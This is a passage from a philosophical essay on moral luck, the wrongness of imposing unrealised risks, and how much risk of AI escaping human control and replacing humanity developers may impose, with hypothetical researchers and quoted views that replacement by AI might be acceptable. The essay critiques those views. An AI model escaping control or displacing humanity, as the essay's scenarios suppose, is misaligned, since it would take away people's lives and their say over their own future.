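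Williams's distinction affects how much credit Owen can take. If the AI stayed under human control because his team's safety methods worked, the project itself succeeded. But suppose the AI was about to escape control when a fire destroyed the data centre, and a safer project later used some of Owen's results to cure the diseases. Owen would then owe his good result to the fire, and he could claim at most to be neither justified nor unjustified. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests this verdict for a Gauguin who succeeded through extrinsic luck, say because an eccentric critic made his mediocre paintings seem good.

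Ruth cannot call her failure extrinsic, because keeping AI under human control was central to her project. The failure lies partly in how the AI system behaved, as Anna's lay partly in Vronsky, but it still counts against the project.

Even when the project alone produced the success, that success adds little to Owen's defence. Before he knew the result, he thought there was a 90% chance of avoiding replacement, with great benefits if all went well. If that prospect was worth a 10% risk of replacement, Owen was justified from the start, and so was Ruth, who faced the same prospect. If it was not, the benefits he now points to do not change that, because the calculation already included them.

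Owen could escape this dilemma by arguing, as Williams does for Gauguin, that nothing could justify the choice until the result was known. But Williams's argument depends on the decision being one that reasoning in advance can do little to settle. Owen had a rough estimate of the risk and could ask, before choosing, whether anyone should run a risk of that size.

Williams gives an example that fits Owen better. A trustee who looks after money for young children may not gamble with it, even if he would be entitled to take the same risk with his own savings. Williams says that this holds even if any profits will certainly go to the children, and that success does nothing to remove the objection. Unlike the trustee, Owen has something of his own at stake, but nearly everything he is gambling with belongs to other people.

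Owen's defenders can reply that a trustee who never takes a risk also lets the children down, and that people go on dying of disease while AI is delayed. This is a serious reply, but it concerns which risks were acceptable beforehand, so it would help Ruth as much as Owen.

### The choice, the life and the gladness

It is hard to say how Gauguin's success is supposed to justify his choice. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, considers six interpretations of Williams and finds problems with all of them. If the value of the paintings justified the choice, it would not matter whether Gauguin failed through lack of talent or through shipwreck, since neither produces great art. If self-realisation justified it, he would not need to succeed, because a man who only wants to spend his days painting can fulfil himself even if he paints badly.

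Two more interpretations appeal to the absence of regret. Lang answers that someone may feel no regret because he has stopped caring about the people he hurt. On the remaining two interpretations, success changes Gauguin's outlook so that he can endorse what he did. But a painter who achieved very little might also come to believe the attempt was worthwhile, and some changes of outlook are for the worse.

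These objections have less force if success justifies only the shape of a person's life. Owen's part in curing diseases may give his life so much of its meaning that he cannot sincerely wish he had done something else. Ruth cannot say the same. This is a real difference in how their lives look to them, but Williams warns that this kind of justification may not enable a person to justify himself to others.

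Williams says that anyone who values Gauguin's paintings has reason to be glad that he succeeded, and therefore that he tried. A patient whose cancer was cured by Owen's AI has the same kind of reason to be glad that Owen took his gamble. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that such gratitude may be misguided, and that it may not settle whether it was better that Gauguin went. The patient can accept this and still be glad of the cure, while thinking that nobody should have taken the risk that led to it. Similarly, someone whose parents met because of a war can be glad to exist and still think the war should not have happened.

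### Complaints that survive success

Williams gives Owen no support if he expects people to stop complaining once they have benefited. Even a successful Gauguin has no right to have his family accept his defence. Williams compares him with politicians who cheat or injure some people to achieve a result that others have good reason to welcome. He thinks the victims' complaints are justified, and that they may reject a defence that everyone else accepts. He also thinks it would be patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to see that their complaints are unjustified.

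Gauguin's decision hurt his family, whereas Owen's benefited most people in his world. They can still complain that Owen staked their lives and their future without their consent, as the trustee staked the children's money. Their gains give them a reason not to press the complaint, and many wouldn't. A sceptic may doubt that a risk gives anyone a complaint if it harmed nobody. If the sceptic is right, nobody has a complaint against Owen, whether or not his project cured anything.

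In a 1993 postscript to the original paper, Williams concedes that his earlier wording may have led readers to think he had found a problem with any informal system for governing how people treat one another. He meant to criticize only one conception of morality, which is supposed to offer shelter from luck. He therefore suggests reserving the word "morality" for that conception and using "ethics" in the more general sense.

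Lang quotes a passage in which Williams also asks what we gain by insisting that a reaction is or is not moral. Someone whom everybody hates and despises, himself included, will get little comfort from hearing that these reactions are not moral. Lang finds this puzzling because it obscures what Gauguin gains from a justification that protects him only against moral criticism.

The postscript makes Williams much less useful to Owen. Ethics in the wider sense includes concern for the people an action directly affects, so those Owen endangered could still hold the gamble against him, even if he argued that it was immoral but that its results put him beyond the reach of morality. He would not answer their resentment by calling it something other than moral blame.

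### When the successors are the judges

Most people would agree that curing diseases is good, but they might disagree about Ruth's world. Suppose AI has replaced humanity there, the AI systems flourish, and some observers call this an improvement.

A reported quarrel between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page is a well-known example of this attitude. Musk testified in the trial over OpenAI that Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over future digital life-forms (Fortune, 2026). His account is first-hand, but it comes from one side of the quarrel. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), also sets its story in 2015, at a birthday party for Musk. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places a quarrel about AI replacing humans at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). Musk also claims that Page spoke of building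 a "digital god", which Page has neither confirmed nor denied, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?*.

The famous quarrel between Page and Musk is weaker evidence than it seems. *Making Sense of the Death Race* presents it as a dispute over whether human extinction was an acceptable loss, but the press account it quotes does not fully support that reading. In that account, Page predicts that humans will merge with machines and that the best of many competing intelligences will win. Musk says the machines will destroy humanity, and Page insists that his utopia is worth pursuing. Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), is more explicit. In a remark quoted on the same page of the paper, he imagines AI systems killing everyone and asks whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

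Even if the successors' world were better, it would not follow that Ruth had acted well. Williams notes that a utilitarian who says it is better that Gauguin left means roughly that it is better that this happened, which does not tell us how to assess his decision. Some consequentialists would disagree, because they think the right act is the one that actually has the best results. They would have to decide whether replacement was good before saying whether Ruth acted wrongly. But they could blame her either way, just as a man who gives a stranger what he believes is poison is still to blame if it accidentally cures him.

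Even if the successors defended Ruth because they owe her their existence, their gratitude would prove little. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case that shows why, and Lang cites R. Jay Wallace's discussion of it. A fourteen-year-old girl has a child, who grows up in hardship because his mother is so young. If she comes to love him, she will be unable to regret her decision to have him. Her lack of regret does not show that she decided rightly, even though she could have foreseen it.

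Williams similarly points out that when people judge their own past, the self who judges is partly a product of the earlier choices. The successors would be entirely a product of Ruth's project, and its developers might even have trained them to approve of it. Their approval therefore cannot clear Ruth of blame, since her own team could have arranged it.

The successors also cannot give up a complaint that belongs to somebody else. Williams lets the people who were wronged decide how far to accept the justification. If humanity has died out, nobody is left to decide. If people have survived but lost control of their future, some might come to prefer their new situation and forgive Ruth, but they could not forgive her on behalf of people who had died or who still objected.

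Even if the successors flourished, the project would have failed by Ruth's own standard, because neither she nor Owen wanted AI to replace humanity. Gauguin could at least point to the paintings he had set out to make. A researcher who had wanted replacement could likewise point to the successors, but he would be admitting that he had meant to take away everyone else's future.

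## Is it wrong to impose a risk that never turns into harm?

Owen harmed nobody, so a sceptic can say that nobody has a complaint against him. But suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping housemate's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, he never does it again, and she never finds out. By the sceptic's reasoning, she has no complaint against him either.

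Philosophers use the term "pure risk" for a risk imposed on someone that never turns into the harm risked. A revolver with ten chambers would match the odds of Owen's project, though it would threaten one person instead of everyone.

Hardly anyone doubts that the housemate did something seriously wrong. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives three signs that an act like this violates the victim's rights. No amount of pleasure, for the housemate or anyone else, could justify it. The victim or a bystander may use force, even extreme force, to prevent it. And if the housemate has no strong reason or excuse, punishing him, perhaps severely, would be legitimate. Yet the woman slept through it unhurt, so it is hard to see how he violated her right not to be harmed.

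If he had told her the next morning, she might have been terrified, bought a lock or moved out. Those would be real harms, but they would come from learning about the risk, which she never did. A 2013 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, uses the same point to argue that if risking is wrong, the reason can be neither the distress it sometimes causes nor the usefulness of deterrence. Someone who cares only about deterrence objects to a risk only because similar risks lead to harm in other cases.

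On the risk-imposition view, exposing others to an unjustified risk is wrong even if no harm follows. The roulette case makes this view attractive but does not show why exposing them is wrong. The competing explanations have different implications for Owen.

### Risk as a harm in itself

Perhaps the housemate harmed the woman after all. In *Is risk a harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) considers a doctor who operates drunk and a pilot who flies a full plane without enough sleep, both without incident. She argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing such a risk on them damages that interest and leaves them worse off, even if they never know.

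Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, thinks a risk cannot itself set back a person's interests, however one defines risk. He imagines Beth aiming a six-shooter at Adam, who has not noticed her. She believes that one chamber holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. If risk depends on Beth's credence, she imposes a one-in-six risk of death on Adam. But her credence exists only in her mind, so it cannot set back any of his interests.

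Finkelstein measures risk by how often acts of a given kind lead to harm, whatever anyone believes, so the blank doesn't count against her view. Rowe has another example that applies to objective risks. Beth connects a gun pointed at Adam to a lottery machine with twenty balls, so that it fires if number 13 comes out. While the balls are tumbling, a perfect predictor of the draw sees that 13 will not come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, but would have a reason to pay if the risk itself were harming Adam. One could reply that nobody really has such predictions, but this reply makes the harm depend on what people know, which brings back the difficulty about beliefs.

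Another argument that risk itself harms people is that, other things being equal, they prefer not to be exposed to a chance of harm, and thwarting that preference may be bad for them. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, replies that people normally want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. A man who hopes for snow so that he can go skiing gains nothing from the snow if he stays at home. Similarly, the sleeping woman seems to lose nothing if the chamber is empty. The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari points out that a newborn baby has no preferences about risk. A thwarted preference therefore cannot explain why playing Russian roulette on a baby would be wrong.

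Counting risk as a harm also leads to implausible totals. Bowen supposes that one person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock and another a 25% chance of the same shock. If the shock is a harm of 100 and each risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered a harm of 50 before anything happens, and the second a harm of 25. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although they seem to have been hurt equally. Finkelstein proposes that the outcome absorbs the harm of the risk, so each total is 100. But then the shock itself makes the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, which is just as hard to believe.

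The dispute is still open. *Undesirably risky affairs* (Zhou 2024) defends the desire-based account while granting that it is widely unpopular. But its failure would do little to excuse the housemate, because Rowe thinks Beth wrongs Adam even though she does not harm him.

### Fewer safe options

John Oberdiek, the legal philosopher whose article the Jotwell review discusses, argues that the wrong in imposing a risk is that it reduces people's autonomy. He follows Joseph Raz, who held that people are autonomous only if they have enough acceptable options for how to live. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. The trap takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps on it. Someone surrounded by enough traps would have very little freedom left, even if by luck he avoided them all.

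Oberdiek's account works well for risks that people have to live around, such as mines buried in a field, but less well for a gunshot. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, discusses his example of a bullet that just misses someone who never knows about it. According to Oberdiek, the person lost the freedom to move safely, since one step to the left would have been fatal. Placani thinks this misses what is wrong with shooting at people. The victim of an attempted murder would complain that somebody had tried to kill her, not that she had one fewer direction to move in. Firing at a person in a coma also doesn't take away any option he could have used.

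The housemate's victim is in much the same position, because she was asleep and making no choices. The housemate put all her future choices at risk, but Bowen argues that risking someone's choices is different from removing them, and she still has all of hers when she wakes up.

Maheshwari raises a difficulty about the size of the risk. A trap that works half the time makes a path unsafe, and so does one that works one time in 200. If all that matters is whether a safe option remains, both traps reduce autonomy equally, but laying the first is surely worse.

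Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, object that neither harm nor lost autonomy can explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world, where earlier events fix everything that happens. In such a world, it was settled long before the cylinder stopped spinning that no bullet would fire. The woman was safe all along, and the outcome looked uncertain only because the housemate was ignorant of it. But nobody would forgive him on learning that physics is deterministic, so the wrong probably lies in what he did given what he knew.

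### Wronging without harming

Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, holds that a risk of harm may be a wrong but cannot be a harm. The case of Beth's blank supports this view. Adam was never in danger, but Beth seems to have wronged him by acting as though his life were hers to take.

Placani disagrees with Perry, arguing that some risks are both wrongs and harms. She considers a person who raises the chance of a harm in order to bring it about, without the victim's consent. Acting for that purpose is wrong unless something such as self-defence justifies it. It also makes the victim a target, which sets back her interest in dignity, or in being treated by others as their moral equal. This happens as soon as the attacker acts, before anyone knows whether he will succeed. Rowe replies that aiming a gun loaded with a blank may be just as much of an affront. If so, the wrongful act causes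 any harm to dignity, and would do so even without the risk.

Placani's main argument may not cover the housemate. She contrasts people who want the harm with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if a driver got hurt. A housemate who wanted a thrill and hoped for an empty chamber is more like Martin. Placani allows that acts like Martin's can be wrong, and that reckless or negligent risks can damage dignity too, but she does not try to settle which such risks do.

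Heidi Hurd takes the most sceptical position. She argues that a risk of wrong cannot itself be a wrong, because the idea would be circular. To risk is to risk some wrong, so the wrong risked has to be something other than risking. Placani answers by distinguishing the wrong the housemate commits by pulling the trigger from the death that might follow, which Hurd's argument conflates. Only the death appears in the description of what he risked, so the description is not circular. This reply seems right. A lie told to cover up a theft is also a wrong, even though its aim is to hide a different one.

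Bowen sketches two possible explanations of what makes the act wrong, if not harm. One is that what people ought to do depends on their evidence, and on the housemate's evidence, the act had a one-in-six chance of killing someone for no benefit. The other is that people have a right to be safe, in the sense that others could not easily have harmed them, and the housemate briefly made the woman unsafe. Similarly, a ball balanced on the tip of a cone is in danger even if it never falls, unlike a ball at the bottom of a hole.

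### The paralysis problem

Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. A driver might hit a pedestrian. Even a man making toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour, though the chance is at most something like one in billions. This is a problem for the view that pure risks can wrong people, because that view naturally suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk. If each of these acts violates that right, and nobody may ever violate a right, people may do almost nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

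Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two replies to this problem. The threshold reply limits the right to risks above a certain size. The compensation reply gives people a right against every risk, but allows others to infringe it under certain conditions, after which they owe something to the people they put at risk. Holm argues that both replies face serious practical problems, and concludes that paralysis "seems fatal" to the right unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

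Smith uses two cases to show why such an account is hard to find. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Before going into the bedroom, the housemate now picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it. His chance of killing the woman is one in 600,000, so he does not violate the right. But doing this for fun would be outrageous, and a bystander could still stop him by force. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because with enough revolvers his chance of killing her falls below the risk from making toast.

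The second case comes from David McCarthy, the main defender of the compensation reply. A man wants to dump a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. With the threshold at one in 500,000, using the pond violates the neighbour's right, but using the river violates nobody's. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Applying the threshold to each person separately therefore seems to favour the option that is far more likely to harm someone.

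McCarthy therefore keeps the right against all risks and denies that rights are absolute. If a man suddenly falls ill and can survive only by taking a stranger's medicine without asking, he infringes the stranger's right but acts permissibly. Similarly, people who drive or make toast constantly infringe others' right against risk, but with sufficient reason. This makes the right very weak, since even wanting a slice of toast is enough to outweigh it, and it is hard to see what such a right protects.

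Requiring compensation raises another problem, and Holm thinks McCarthy's own version of this requirement brings the paralysis back. If people had to pay for every risk they imposed, a driver would owe something to everyone he passed on the way to work. Requiring payment only when harm followed would give nothing to people exposed to risks that never led to harm, and those who died could not collect.

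McCarthy also has to explain why roulette with 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, he appeals to intentions. The roulette player means to impose a risk, while the man at the toaster merely foresees one. But Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster. Someone offers him a slice of toast to play the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. He has no wish to endanger her and may even regret having to, but if he accepts, he is hardly better than someone who plays for the sake of the risk, because he is willing to impose it for so little.

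### How normal the harm would be

Smith thinks the threshold reply fails because it measures risk only by probability. He proposes a second measure, normic risk, which depends on how abnormal the harm would be. Harm is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation.

If a Russian roulette player killed his victim, nobody would ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and that one was as normal a place for it as any other. Adding revolvers would make the death less probable, but it would not need any more explanation. Similarly, any particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely improbable, but needs no explanation when it comes up. But if a man making toast started a fire that killed his neighbour, everyone would want to know how the fire started, why it spread and why he did not put it out.

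We can make the measure more exact by ranking possible courses of events from most to least normal, starting at zero. An outcome's abnormality is the rank of the most normal way the act could lead to it, minus the rank of the most normal way the act could turn out. This is zero for a death from roulette, however many revolvers there are, and large for a death from making toast. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that could harm them when the harm's abnormality is below some threshold, so the housemate violates this right but the man making toast does not.

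The two measures can conflict. Suppose a high fence and penalties for trespassing now keep people away from the river. Anyone harmed by the chemical must have climbed the fence and ignored the penalties, which calls for an explanation. But the probability of harm can stay the same if the few people who get in are more likely to fall ill.

| Where the chemical goes | Chance of harm for each person | Chance that someone is harmed | Would harm need a special explanation? |
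|---|---|---|---|
| Pond, one neighbour | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | No |
| Open river, a million people | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 63% | No |
| Fenced river, a million people | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 63% | Yes |

Smith's normalcy measure gives the answer most people want for the open river, since the man violates a million rights by using the river and one by using the pond. When the river is fenced, the overall probability that someone is hurt is still about 630 times higher for the river than for the pond. Yet by Smith's measure, using the river now violates nobody's right, while using the pond violates his neighbour's.

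Many people will think that the fenced river is still worse. Smith suggests that they should stop trying to derive this verdict from individual rights alone, and he may be right. If so, a right against normic risk cannot fully explain why endangering people is wrong, because a 63% chance of hurting somebody matters even when each victim would have had to climb a fence.

He offers a tentative reason why normalcy should matter. If making toast led to a death, the man who made it would not be fully responsible, because faulty wiring or a gas leak would have played a part, but a roulette player who killed someone would be, no matter how many empty revolvers he had chosen from.

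### A risk to everyone at once

The risk of replacement differs from these cases in three ways. Nearly everyone is exposed to it. Almost nobody can opt out, because Owen's project could reach people wherever they live. And nobody can compensate the victims afterwards, whether humanity has died out or permanently lost control of its future.

If unwanted risk is a harm, Owen harmed billions of people, though perhaps not babies or those who would have welcomed replacement. It is much harder to say how badly he harmed them. Finkelstein measures risk by how often similar acts lead to harm, but Maheshwari objects that this frequency depends on which acts count as similar. The same air passenger might face a 50% risk when classed as someone in a defective plane and a 5% risk when classed as someone flying on a Thursday. Planes at least have records from which to calculate frequencies. There is no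 long series of projects like Owen's in which some replaced humanity and others did not, so it is unclear what frequency could give the size of the risk he imposed.

Oberdiek's explanation fits Owen's case better than the housemate's. Most of the people Owen endangers are awake and making plans, and his project puts them at risk whatever they choose. A person who learns of a minefield can walk around it, but nobody can avoid replacement by choosing a different career or country. The same objections still apply, however, because babies have no choices to lose yet, and in a deterministic world where the project was always going to end safely, every option was safe.

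Those who think that imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them have the simplest case against Owen. He staked everyone's lives on odds that he himself put at one in ten. If engineers later proved that his system could never have escaped human control, he would be in Beth's position when she finds the blank. He would have endangered nobody, but he would still have treated other people's lives as his to gamble with. Perry's position is compatible with this charge, and so are Placani's remarks on recklessness. Placani's main argument does not establish it, because Owen did not aim at harm.

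Owen would have a poor defence if he said only that he never wanted the risk and put up with it for the sake of the cures. The man who plays roulette for toast can say the same about his breakfast. Owen therefore has to rely on how much more his project offers than toast.

Two of the problems for a threshold are much less serious here. A 10% chance is 50,000 times as high as one in 500,000, so the exact threshold hardly matters, although the limit for a risk to everyone, and whether consent could raise it, need separate arguments. The puzzle about the river doesn't arise either. Each person downstream can face a tiny risk while the total is large because their risks are separate. Replacement would affect everyone together, so the chance that Owen's project takes away any one person's future is roughly the chance that it takes away everyone's.

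On Smith's measure, the verdict depends on how replacement would come about. If Owen's team has no reliable way to control the system, the AI's escape would need no special explanation, so Owen would violate everyone's right even if the probability were one in a million. But if several independent, well-tested safeguards would all have to fail together for replacement to happen, it would demand an explanation. In that case, he might not violate anyone's right, even if the probability were 10%.

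This gives developers a good reason to build real safeguards and not just argue for a lower probability. But it is very hard to accept that a 10% chance of ending humanity could violate nobody's rights just because the disaster would be surprising. Smith mentions that we could avoid this conclusion by recognising a right against risk that is high on either measure. That would not help with the fenced river, where each person's risk is only one in a million. With replacement, everyone's risk is 10%, so on this combined view Owen violates everyone's right whether or not his safeguards are good.

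Fewer theories clear Owen. If Hurd is right, Owen did no wrong merely by imposing the risk, though someone who agrees with her could still think badly of the character of a man who would take it. He also did no wrong if an act can wrong people only by harming them and pure risk is not a harm. Both positions also clear the housemate, at least for the risk he imposed, and most people will count that against them.

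Only McCarthy's position could excuse Owen without excusing the housemate, because it makes the verdict depend on the reasons for the act. The housemate infringed the woman's right only for his own amusement, while Owen's reasons were curing diseases and creating widespread wealth, with much of the benefit going to the people he endangered. If an infringement is permissible only when the person can compensate for the harm he risks, Owen's is impermissible, because nobody could compensate for humanity's replacement, whereas the man who takes the medicine can replace it. But if strong enough reasons can justify an infringement without compensation, Owen can admit that he infringed the right of everyone alive and still claim that he was justified.

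## How much risk may a few people impose on everyone?

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Owen fits most of this definition, because he knows about the risk and a 10% chance of humanity's replacement is clearly substantial. The remaining question is whether the risk was unjustifiable. If his reasons for taking it were good enough, he did nothing wrong, even if he infringed everyone's right against risk, and neither he nor Ruth deserves blame for it.

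### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins his paper on AI risk with an imaginary taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift, and the impatient driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes you would refuse. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who at the time had to decide whether to release the AI model GPT-5.

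Häggström notes three differences between the driver and Altman, and thinks that all three give Altman more reason for restraint. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are also much higher with AI, because a model that might benefit many millions of customers might also kill eight billion people. Finally, the driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

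The second difference is less one-sided than he suggests, because AI raises the possible gain as well as the possible loss. A passenger with 40 years left to live would give up 1% of them on average, or about 146 days, to save five minutes. Owen's gamble, with a 10% chance of death, would take four years from her on average, but it would still lengthen her life on average if success added more than about four and a half years to it. An AI that cured most diseases might do that. The taxi ride is clearly not worth the risk, but it takes further argument to show that Owen's project isn't either.

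### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström would not object to the release of GPT-5 if it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. He thinks that even crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a chain of events ending in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. The limit on acceptable risk must therefore be above 10⁻³⁰.

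He then considers a chance of one in a million. Multiplying it by eight billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he has doubts about this kind of calculation, because a tiny probability can outweigh everything else when the stakes are large enough. It resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

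Counting future generations makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, which would raise the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Some of his larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies or live on as computer programs, give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Anyone who took those figures literally could not justify even crossing a street. Häggström therefore takes the 8,000 deaths seriously but does not conclude from them alone that a one-in-a-million risk is forbidden. He also leaves future people out of his argument because he thinks the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act.

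His doubts do not help Owen, because a one-in-ten chance is not minute. If replacement meant extinction, Owen's gamble would amount to 800 million expected deaths, and we can take that seriously without any special theory of tiny probabilities.

### The Faust parameter

Another way to look for a limit is to ask people what risk they would accept. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%, because he wanted to know such things as the true quantum theory of gravity and why anything exists.

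Häggström gives a different reason when he reports the figure. He says Aaronson would accept the 2% because humanity faces so many other threats and AI might save us from them. Aaronson does wonder in the same post whether AI could help with other crises, but he doesn't include that hope in his definition.

Some readers also mistook the 2% for a forecast. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* with his actual forecast of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which also happened to be about 2%. He thought the race at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his discussion of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he says he is convinced that governments need to be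 more cautious about AI and wishes he had reached this position earlier.

Häggström declines to give an exact value for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He adds that before releasing a model, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small.

Owen's 10% is five times Aaronson's figure and more than 30,000 times the limit of about three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. But even a risk below 2% would not be acceptable just because Aaronson would accept it. In the legend, Faust stakes only his own soul, but Aaronson would mostly be staking what belongs to other people, as Williams's gambling trustee does.

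### How repeated risks add up

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it should also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from rival companies. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* such releases safely is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of a catastrophe is 18% after ten releases and passes 50% at the 35th. With Owen's 10% risk per project, it passes 50% at the seventh project.

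Each of 35 developers could then say that his own release stayed within the limit, although together they had made extinction more likely than not. To keep the total at 2%, each could accept a risk of only about one in 1,700. Aaronson's definition suggests that the 2% should be a total, because it is the risk accepted in a single bargain and humanity needs to learn the answers only once. But no developer knows how many releases others will make, so none can easily work out a fair share of the risk.

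The calculation changes if the risks are not independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current safety methods don't work, in which case the first release will be fatal. If the methods do work, every release is safe. The total risk stays at 2% however many releases there are, because surviving the first one proves that the methods work.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every release carries a 4% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. The average risk per release is still 2%, but the chance of a catastrophe within 35 releases is 38% instead of 51%. Each safe release is also some evidence that the releases carry no risk. After 35 safe releases, the probability that they do carry a risk falls from 50% to about 19%.

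This gives developers only limited comfort, because new models are usually more capable than earlier ones, and surviving a weak model is little evidence that people will survive a strong one. Häggström thinks no model has yet caused a society-wide disaster mostly because none has been capable enough to seriously strain the tests that companies run before release. If the risk grows as models improve, the total risk could pass one half well before the 35th release.

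### Justifying a risk to each person

Expected deaths combine everyone's losses into one total, and contractualists reject this way of deciding what is right. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version of contractualism, holds that an act is permissible only if it can be justified to each person. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, explains that this means the act must follow principles no one could reasonably reject, and that the person with the largest complaint against a principle seems to have the most reason to reject it.

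In Scanlon's example, Jones is lying in a television transmitter room, getting extremely painful electric shocks. The broadcaster can save him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but no single viewer would have a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's, so the broadcaster should interrupt the match.

Contractualists disagree about what counts as a person's complaint when nobody knows how things will turn out. The ex ante form of the theory bases the complaint on that person's prospects before the act, so a small chance of death gives only a small complaint. The ex post form bases it on the losses people would end up with. Johann Frick defends the ex ante form in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) criticises Frick's view after setting out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million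 children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What it does | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but paralyses one leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Gives each child a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | Fails for 1,000 children whose names are known | Certain death | Death |

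Both forms of the theory imply that a doctor should choose the first vaccine over the third, but they differ on whether to choose the first over the second. If all the children receive the second, about 1,000 will die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. On the ex post form, that child's complaint outweighs the complaint of a child left with a paralysed leg, so the doctor should choose the first vaccine.

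Frick would choose the second. Suppose the life of one of the children, Ann, would be worth 10 if she stayed healthy, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she died. The first vaccine gives her 8 for certain, and the second gives her 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second for her, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell each child that she did what was in their own best interest.

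Rüger replies that this reasoning gives too much weight to not knowing who will die. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will only disfigure the people in them. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save that person. But if the boxes are opaque and even the hostages don't know who is where, Frick's view implies that you should let the villain shoot at the ordinary box, because each hostage then has only a one-in-26 chance of dying and would almost certainly be disfigured if he shot at the others. Rüger sees no reason why hiding who is in the ordinary box should make it right to let that person die.

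Replacement differs from the vaccines because it would happen to everyone or to no one, so nobody can point to a victim who is certain to die. This is a problem for the ex post form. Zameska describes a version that counts an outcome in full however improbable it is, so even a 10⁻³⁰ risk of extinction would give everyone the same complaint as certain death. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a more general dilemma, in which ex post objections make the risks of most public policy hard to justify, while the ex ante form may turn into ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

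Steuwer, who defends a form of the ex ante view, thinks that ex post contractualists should discount complaints by how unlikely the harm is. In Owen's case, the person who ends up worst off has a 10% chance of being harmed, and so does everyone else. The complaint against replacement is therefore equally strong on the ex ante and ex post views. But the two views can still differ about the people whom the project might save.

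Suppose a disease will kill one person in a million, and nobody knows who. A project would certainly cure it but has a one-in-500,000 chance of killing everyone. On the ex ante form, the project is wrong because it doubles each person's chance of dying. On the discounted ex post form, it is permissible. Without it, about 8,000 people will certainly die, and each has a full complaint, while any complaint against the project is discounted because the chance of death is only one in 500,000. The project's expected death toll is 16,000, twice that of the disease. The ex post form is therefore more permissive than the ex ante form in this case, although it was more cautious about vaccines.

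The ex ante form handles this case better, but it also gives Owen a promising argument. A woman who will die within a year unless AI finds a cure has a powerful complaint against stopping his project, while a healthy child can complain only of a 10% chance of death. If the strongest complaint decides the matter, it makes no difference that billions of people are in the child's position.

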